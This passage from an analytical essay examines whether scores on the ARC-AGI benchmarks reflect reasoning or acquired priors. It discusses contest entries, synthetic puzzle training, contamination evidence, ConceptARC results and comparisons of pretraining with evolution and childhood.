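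Not every low score has such an explanation yet. ARC Prize lists Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, at 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. One wrong cell makes the answer to a grid puzzle incorrect, so the model must be able to read grids accurately, at least up to 30 by 30 cells. Frames in ARC-AGI-3 games can have more than four times as many cells, which may still cause it trouble. The games also require the model to explore, remember and work out an unstated goal, and the score does not separate these abilities.

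### Is finding the right objects part of reasoning?

All these attempts at diagnosis assume that there is a point where perception ends and reasoning begins. David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter disputed this in 1992, in *High-Level Perception, Representation, and Analogy*. They criticized programs that found analogies, such as the one between an atom and the solar system, in descriptions that people had prepared. Once someone has written down that planets revolve around the sun and electrons around the nucleus, and left out nearly everything else known about both, the analogy is almost complete. Chalmers, French and Hofstadter thought that finding the right description was the hard part, and that it could not be done beforehand, because the right description depends on the analogy one is trying to draw.

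Their argument applies well to ARC, where a solver has to find the grouping and the rule together. Suppose a puzzle counts two red cells that touch at a corner as one object, and a model treats them as two. The model identified every cell correctly but failed to infer the grouping from the demonstration pairs. Someone sorting its errors would probably still say that it misread the demonstrations. If the 86% share of perception errors includes cases like this, some of them are actually reasoning errors.

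The two-stage experiment gives the most direct evidence against the strong version of this view. Descriptions written without sight of the other images raised scores by 11 to 13 points, but they should hardly have helped if the right grouping always depended on the rule. People seem to agree on much of what a picture contains before they know the task, and a model can lack that basic skill.

Banwait's work on the format of the briefing supports the other side, although Banwait offers it as evidence about perception. Banwait graded several ways of presenting a game against a 28-point answer key written in advance. A plain text version listed every cell, the connected groups of cells and the objects' movements. It was accurate but scored only three points, because it did not identify the player, the goal or any gauge. A version that included a guess about each object's role, and a quick action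 to check each guess, scored 20. Adding geometric relations, such as which areas are reachable, raised the score to 25. Most of the improvement therefore came from interpreting the objects rather than seeing them more accurately.

Banwait's program was also better at geometry than at identifying roles on 23 games that were not used to design it. Its geometric statements were always correct, but its guesses about roles from a single frame were right only 6% to 50% of the time. Fixed rules can compute that a region is closed, but learning that a block is the player requires pressing a key and seeing what moves.

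The object lists for GPT-4 fit the same pattern, since they helped little on puzzles where a suitable grouping was still to be found.

How to interpret a low score depends on which part of perception the model lacks. Human solvers can simply see which cells are next to each other, and the test is not meant to measure this, so a model that fails because it lacks this ability is at an unfair disadvantage. But the designers deliberately left the choice between possible groupings open and put the evidence for it in the demonstration pairs, so making that choice is part of what the test measures.

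A tester could distinguish weak reasoning from a missing prior by giving a model a complete list of which cells in each grid are adjacent, without mentioning objects. If the model then solves puzzles it failed before, it was missing a prior. If it still fails, the tester could add several correct ways to group the cells and let the model choose. A model that is given the grouping the puzzle requires but picks another has a problem with abstraction.

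## Does a high score show reasoning or acquired priors?

The winner of the 2025 ARC Prize contest solved 24.03% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The 2026 winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25%, according to results the foundation released on December 4. Faisal reports that four teams passed 85%, the threshold for the Grand Prize.

Entries run without internet access on four graphics cards, and Chollet and colleagues allow twelve hours for 240 puzzles that the developers have never seen. That is three minutes per puzzle, while people take about five. A system can't look anything up, though it can still use whatever it learned beforehand. Chollet's fairness rules require all test-takers to have similar priors, but the leading entries start from language models whose training covers far more than core knowledge.

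### How a leading entry works

Frieder describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard, which also uses hidden puzzles. The entry uses Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open language model with more than 100 billion weights. To fit the model onto the contest's hardware, the developers removed parts of it and stored most of the rest in three bits per weight. Several agents work on each puzzle in separate workspaces, each writing and testing programs that turn inputs into outputs. Another agent, the refiner, inspects the solutions and revises the candidate answers.

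The search draws on what the language model learned in training instead of a DSL's handwritten operations. The model can write Python, and its training data included many descriptions of borders, rotations, mazes and map keys. All of this is acquired knowledge in Chollet's sense. A much smaller model with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the same leaderboard, so pretraining seems to help a lot, although the two entries also differ in size and method.

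But pretraining alone doesn't explain the score. The entry described in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) used the same language model, also with a tool for checking programs, and scored 56.67%. The gap of more than 30 points must come from what the two teams did with the model, including any further training. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary choices rather than any single component.

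A smaller model in the same family provides cleaner evidence. According to Nguyen and Trinh, the ARC Prize Foundation tested Qwen3.8-27B without the contest's time limit and measured 22.8% at low reasoning effort and 42.4% at very high effort. The model had the same weights, and therefore the same stored knowledge, both times. If it were only recalling answers, longer reasoning should have added little, but the score nearly doubled. The foundation also notes in *ARC-AGI-3* that language models that answer without reasoning still did badly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, long after its public puzzles had spread across the internet.

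This rules out the simplest kind of recall, but a model could still have learned the reasoning by practising on similar puzzles. The foundation says that current models still depend on training for particular tasks, but now learn chains of reasoning for those tasks as well as the answers.

### When practice replaces inference

ARC's original defences against memorization were its private scoring puzzles and a different rule for every puzzle. In *ARC-AGI-3* the foundation explains how a developer could get around both without ever seeing a private puzzle:

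1. Ask a model to invent new puzzles in the style of the public ones.
2. Have it solve them, and check the answers automatically.
3. Train the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers.
4. Repeat, with the improved model, until there are millions of puzzles.

If the private puzzles are like the public ones, most will closely resemble a puzzle in the training data. The foundation calls this a "dense sampling of the task space".

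A rough calculation shows why millions might be enough. Suppose every puzzle combines a few ideas from a set of 50, such as "slide until contact" or "recolour by size".

| Ideas per puzzle | Possible combinations |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 |
| 3 | 19,600 |
| 4 | 230,300 |
| 5 | 2,118,760 |

Three million random puzzles with four ideas each would include nearly every combination. A solver trained on them would still have to identify the combination in each puzzle, but it would no longer have to put one together for the first time. In real puzzles, the same ideas can interact in different ways, so the true numbers are larger.

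Chollet's formula would give such a solver less credit for each correct answer, but the ordinary ARC score does not.

NVARC, the 2025 winner, is a public example of such training. Nguyen and Trinh report that its developers trained a model with four billion weights on 3.26 million samples from 104,539 puzzles, about 90% of them synthetic. A person would need about 870 hours to work through that many puzzles if they were as easy as those in ARC-AGI-1, and 8,700 hours, or more than four years of full-time work, if they were as hard as those in ARC-AGI-2. Human test-takers normally haven't seen any such puzzles before. Even so, NVARC solved only a quarter of the private puzzles, so this much practice did not turn ARC-AGI-2 into a recall test for a small model.

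Nguyen and Trinh tried to do better with more carefully made puzzles. They wrote a small language for grid rules and had a program pick 12,000 rules that all behaved differently on a fixed set of test inputs. They generated 95,993 puzzles from these rules. They accepted a puzzle only if its pairs ruled out a list of similar rules and if none of 12 programs that try shortcuts, such as copying or cropping the input, could solve it.

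Further training on these puzzles did not help the NVARC model. Training on 1,920 records of real ARC puzzles raised its average score on hidden puzzles from 28.96% to 31.72%. This 2.76-point gain is modest, given that scores from repeated runs of the same system had a standard deviation of 1.94 points.

The synthetic puzzles differed from ARC in several ways. Every input had six colours and a colour key along its border, and 83.5% of the outputs were smaller than their inputs, compared with about 24% in ARC-AGI-2. The model learned to solve puzzles of this kind but did not improve on ARC. This counts against the idea that training on any large set of puzzles will prepare a model for the test. It is also evidence against the model having a general skill at inferring rules, since that skill should have carried over to ARC.

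Versions of Qwen3.8-27B tuned for ARC solved 30% to 33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation inputs in a single attempt, but only three to five of 30 synthetic puzzles (10% to 17%). The synthetic puzzles had larger grids, though, and Nguyen and Trinh didn't check whether people could solve them.

They also ran part of the foundation's loop on a small scale, by training Qwen3.8-27B on 1,036 of its own chains of reasoning that had led to correct answers. This training and a better procedure for using the model during the test raised its score from 26.81% to 44.03%, but most of the gain came from the procedure. The large AI companies can run the loop with thousands of times as many puzzles, and outsiders can't see whether they do. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* surveys 82 approaches and concludes that whether the higher scores of larger models reflect better reasoning, contamination with test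 data or tuning to the benchmark can't be determined.

### The colour code

The foundation believes that dense sampling has already affected ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, either by accident or on purpose. Its evidence is a line from the reasoning of Gemini 3 Deep Think, a Google model it was testing: "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." These are the colours ARC usually displays for 3 and 6, but its files contain only digits, and the foundation's prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours.

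The model is unlikely to have got both of these right by luck, since assigning ten colour names to ten digits at random would do so one time in 90. It wasn't using another common code either. In the standard numbering of colours for text terminals, green is 2 and magenta is 5. The model must have recognized the grids as ARC puzzles, or at least associated digit grids of this kind with ARC's colours.

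The trace proves much less about how the model found its answer. The public puzzles have been online since 2019, along with the colour code, programs for displaying the puzzles and many papers about them. A model trained on a large part of the internet would probably pick up the code even if its developers had never thought about ARC. The trace doesn't show that the model had seen the private puzzles, that it had trained on millions of imitations, or that anyone at Google intended it to do well on the test. Knowing that 3 is green also doesn't help to find a rule, because the colours are arbitrary.

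The knowledge that comes with the colour code may help. A model familiar with ARC will probably also know its grid conventions, such as lines that serve as dividers, while a person may have to infer them from the demonstration pairs. The trace is therefore good evidence that the model brought acquired knowledge about ARC to the test, but it is little evidence of how many points that knowledge was worth.

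To find out, a tester could disguise the puzzles without changing their rules. The tester could replace the digits with unfamiliar symbols, use a different background symbol in each puzzle and change the layout of the text. If the score fell sharply, the model had depended on recognizing the format, although some of the drop might come from the symbols being harder to read.

### Keeping hidden puzzles unfamiliar

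The foundation's main remedy is to make private tasks differ in kind from anything public. If both sets come from the same pool, a developer can prepare for the private set by practising on the public one. Practising on imitations of the public games helps less when the private games contain mechanisms that no public game has. This change need not harm the comparison with people, since they arrive without practice on either set, and the foundation can check that they still succeed on the private games.

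Its other safeguard is the novelty check for ARC-AGI-3 games, under which two games are probably too similar if one program can solve both at half the combined length of two separate programs. The check is lenient, and it compares games only two at a time, which leaves a gap that matters for dense sampling. Suppose a new game needs a 100-line program. Half of its lines also occur in the 100-line program for an older game A, and the other half in the 100-line program for an older game B. One program for both the new game and A would have 150 lines instead of 200. That is only a quarter shorter, so the pair passes, as does the pair with B. Yet a system that has mastered both A and B already has every line it needs for the new game and only has to combine them. Combining them does test reasoning, but it is easier than one would expect of a game that passed the check.

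Comparing a model's scores on public and private games doesn't settle whether it is reasoning or relying on acquired priors. Zeng and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games and 7.78% on the semi-private ones, a hidden set that the foundation uses to test commercial models. The gap could mean that the model benefited from familiarity with the public games, but the designers also made the public games easier. Human results on both sets would help, because if people's scores fell in the same proportion, difficulty alone would explain the gap.

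Later results are hard to dismiss as recall. ARC Prize measured 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra with its Standard harness on the semi-private games, whose contents are unpublished. Frieder's entry for the ARC-AGI-3 contest scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard. Its developers trained no weights on the test games and gave it no learned strategy for exploring. Each agent tests guesses about the rules with short series of actions, and records in files which rules it has confirmed and which it has ruled out. The agents therefore learn during the test, and anyone can read what they learned in the files. The language model may still have been trained on many similar games.

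### Testing a concept instead of a puzzle

Another approach is to test each concept with many different puzzles. A solver that gets one counting puzzle right may have counted, or it may have found another pattern that happened to fit. In *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, Arseny Moskvichev, Victor Odouard and Melanie Mitchell argue that only success on many varied puzzles about a concept shows that a solver has grasped it.

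ConceptARC contains ten new handmade puzzles for each of 16 concepts from ARC, with three test inputs per puzzle. The puzzles are simple, but each concept appears in quite different forms. For sameness, the solver keeps only the objects with the same shape in one puzzle and only the lines with the same direction in another. In a third, a grey line divides the grid in two, and the solver copies both halves if they are identical and only the left half otherwise.

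The researchers tested 415 people, after excluding 67 who were inattentive or gave no sensible explanations. They also tested GPT-4 and the two best programs from the 2020 contest. Each person and program had three attempts. The table gives the percentage of test inputs solved for a few of the concepts, and the last row gives the average for all 16.

| Concept | People | 2020 winner | 2020 runner-up | GPT-4 |
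|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extend to boundary | 93 | 77 | 47 | 7 |
| Move to boundary | 91 | 37 | 30 | 20 |
| Top and bottom, 2D | 95 | 60 | 57 | 23 |
| Top and bottom, 3D | 93 | 50 | 3 | 20 |
| Copy | 94 | 23 | 27 | 23 |
| Count | 88 | 60 | 40 | 13 |
| All 16 concepts | 91 | 51 | 28 | 19 |

People scored between 83% and 97% on every concept, but the programs' scores varied much more. The winner was good at extending a line to a boundary but did less than half as well at moving an object to one, although both tasks depend on recognizing where the boundary is. The runner-up nearly always failed when "top" and "bottom" referred to depth. Such uneven scores, which a single total would have hidden, are better explained by a collection of separate tricks than by a general concept.

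The method depends on the puzzles being new to the solver. They were new in 2023, but NVARC's training data included ConceptARC, so a high score for NVARC would be weak evidence that it grasps the concepts. Someone would have to write new variations for each generation of systems. The researchers doubted that a program could write interesting ones unless it already understood the concepts.

### The right answer by another rule

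A tester can also ask solvers to state the rule they used. Beger, Yi and colleagues, again including Mitchell, did this in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), testing three reasoning models from 2025 on all 480 ConceptARC test inputs. The models received the grids as digits or as images and gave both a rule and an answer. The team compared these with answers and explanations it had collected from people in the original study. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the first attempt, with the models at medium reasoning effort.

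| Solver | Grids as text | Grids as images | Images, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1 | 5.6 | 29.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2 | 5.2 | 6.9 |
| People | Not tested | 73.0 | Not tested |

o3 was more accurate than people when it received text, but its accuracy was very low when it received images. The stated rules complicate both results. Beger and colleagues sorted them by hand into three classes: rules that fit the demonstration pairs and used the intended concept, rules that fit the pairs in an unintended way, and rules that did not fit.

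In one puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects. A person and Claude both wrote almost exactly that. Gemini instead sorted the shapes by size, broke ties by the numerical value of their colours, and removed the first two. This rule fitted the demonstration pairs but gave a wrong answer on the test. o3 proposed removing all the smallest objects, which did not fit the demonstrations.

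In another puzzle, the solver has to return the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to take the least frequent values, sort them and return the second smallest. An invented version shows how this can work:

| Row of cells | Middle cell | Second-smallest number |
|---|---|---|
| 3 5 8 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 4 9 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 3 5 | 3 | 5 |

The two rules give the same answer for the first two rows and different answers for the third. If the test input resembles the first two rows, a solver using the unintended rule gets full marks, as Claude did in the real puzzle.

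These mistakes reveal acquired knowledge. The digits in ARC only label colours, but a model trained on text has learned that 8 is more than 3 and that sorting numbers is often useful. Infants have no core system for ranking magenta above green. A tester could detect reliance on the order of the digits by shuffling the labels. In a row of three different colours, a random relabelling gives the middle cell the middle number only a third of the time, so a rule based on that order would soon stop fitting the demonstration pairs.

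With text, the best models captured the intended concept considerably less often than people did, even when their accuracy was similar. With images, a substantial share of the models' rules were the intended ones even though their answers were wrong. The models often misjudged the size of the grid, for example. Beger and colleagues conclude that accuracy can overestimate a model's abstract reasoning in text and underestimate it in images.

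The comparison with people has some weaknesses. People explained only the puzzles they had solved, so there are no stated rules for their failures. They also saw colours, which have no obvious order, whereas someone who received the digits might well have noticed that the middle number was always the answer. A model's stated rule may also differ from the one it used, but the stated rule matched the model's answer in over 90% of the cases the team checked.

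People take shortcuts too. One ARC-AGI-1 puzzle requires the solver to rotate or reflect a framed pattern until it matches a few coloured cells around it. LeGris and colleagues suggest that a person who gets it wrong might be following a simpler rule, always applying the same rotation or reflection and ignoring the coloured cells. That rule stays within the priors that the test assumes, because it treats the pattern as an object that can turn. Gemini's rule in the earlier puzzle was more complicated than the intended one and fell outside those priors, because it depended on an accident of the file format.

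### Is pretraining the counterpart of evolution and childhood?

Taken literally, Chollet's rules would disqualify most of the leading systems, which were trained on material about programming, geometry, video games and ARC itself. The foundation also argues in *ARC-AGI-3* that current models reason well only in fields where they have enough knowledge and a program can check their answers, whereas human reasoning "is *not* bound by domain knowledge".

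People, like machines, reason better about what they know. When Dubey and colleagues removed the familiar pictures from a game, people played it worse.

The best argument for admitting pretrained models is that people also bring prior knowledge to a test. Evolution shaped the human brain over hundreds of millions of years, and a child then spends years looking, handling and listening before anyone shows it a puzzle. A network with random weights has had neither advantage. On this view, pretraining makes up for the difference, and a fair test should begin after it, just as a test of people begins after childhood. The source of the knowledge shouldn't matter as long as the solver still has to reason from it. The analogy can be checked on three points.

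The human genome has about three billion letters, each of which can carry two bits, so it holds less than 0.8 gigabytes, and only part of that can concern the brain. Even NVARC's small model takes up about eight gigabytes at the usual two bytes per weight. Evolution therefore had little room for detailed knowledge and could pass on only fairly general tendencies, while a language model can store many particular puzzles. The comparison is rough because the weights don't use their full capacity and because people learn a huge amount in childhood that is not in their genes.

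The amount of experience also matters less than its relevance, and most of a language model's training text has nothing to do with grids. But a child gets general experience of objects and space, with no practice at inferring rules from pairs of coloured grids, while NVARC was trained on over 100,000 puzzles. The analogy with a child works for ordinary pretraining on text, images and video, but not for training on imitation puzzles, which is more like preparing a child for an entrance exam.

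Developers of ARC contest entries choose their training data to produce good scores, and Chollet's idea of developer-aware generalization is meant to discount such choices. Nobody arranged human evolution or an ordinary childhood for that purpose. A company that trains a general language model is somewhere in between, because ARC puzzles may enter its data by accident.

People have an advantage of their own on ARC, because its designers picked priors that humans have and, in the later versions, kept only tasks that at least two people had solved. A machine with different priors has to acquire the human ones, and the foundation recommends training on the public puzzles for this purpose. Some targeted training is therefore legitimate, but it becomes a problem when it also supplies the rules of the hidden puzzles.

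Neither evolution nor childhood gives people practice at sliding red shapes towards blue ones on a grid, so practically every ARC puzzle is new to them. How new a held-out puzzle is to a model depends on how similar it is to the closest puzzle in the model's training. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* proposes checking whether a system's ability carries over to the next version of the test. The score should drop less on a new format for a model that has learned to infer rules than for one that has mainly practised the old format.

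By this check, similar scores can mean different things. Inkling 2 Small does very well on both sets of grid puzzles but scores below 3% on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Heavy practice on grid puzzles would produce this pattern, though other weaknesses could too. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 70.3% on the games even with the Standard harness. Its developers may have trained it on games as well, but practice would explain its scores only if it covered two very different formats.

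A more direct check would compare each hidden puzzle with its nearest relatives in the training data. Nguyen and Trinh ran a similar check on their own synthetic puzzles, comparing them with 19,721 others while allowing for rotation, reflection and changes of colour, and found no matches. Such a search detects copies, but it would miss a puzzle that applies the same rule to different grids, which is the kind of overlap that dense sampling produces. To find that overlap, researchers would need to compare the rules themselves and have access to everything the model had trained on. The organizers have made the winning contest entries open source, which helps with the first stage of such a comparison but doesn't reveal what data the underlying language models were trained on before the contestants downloaded them.
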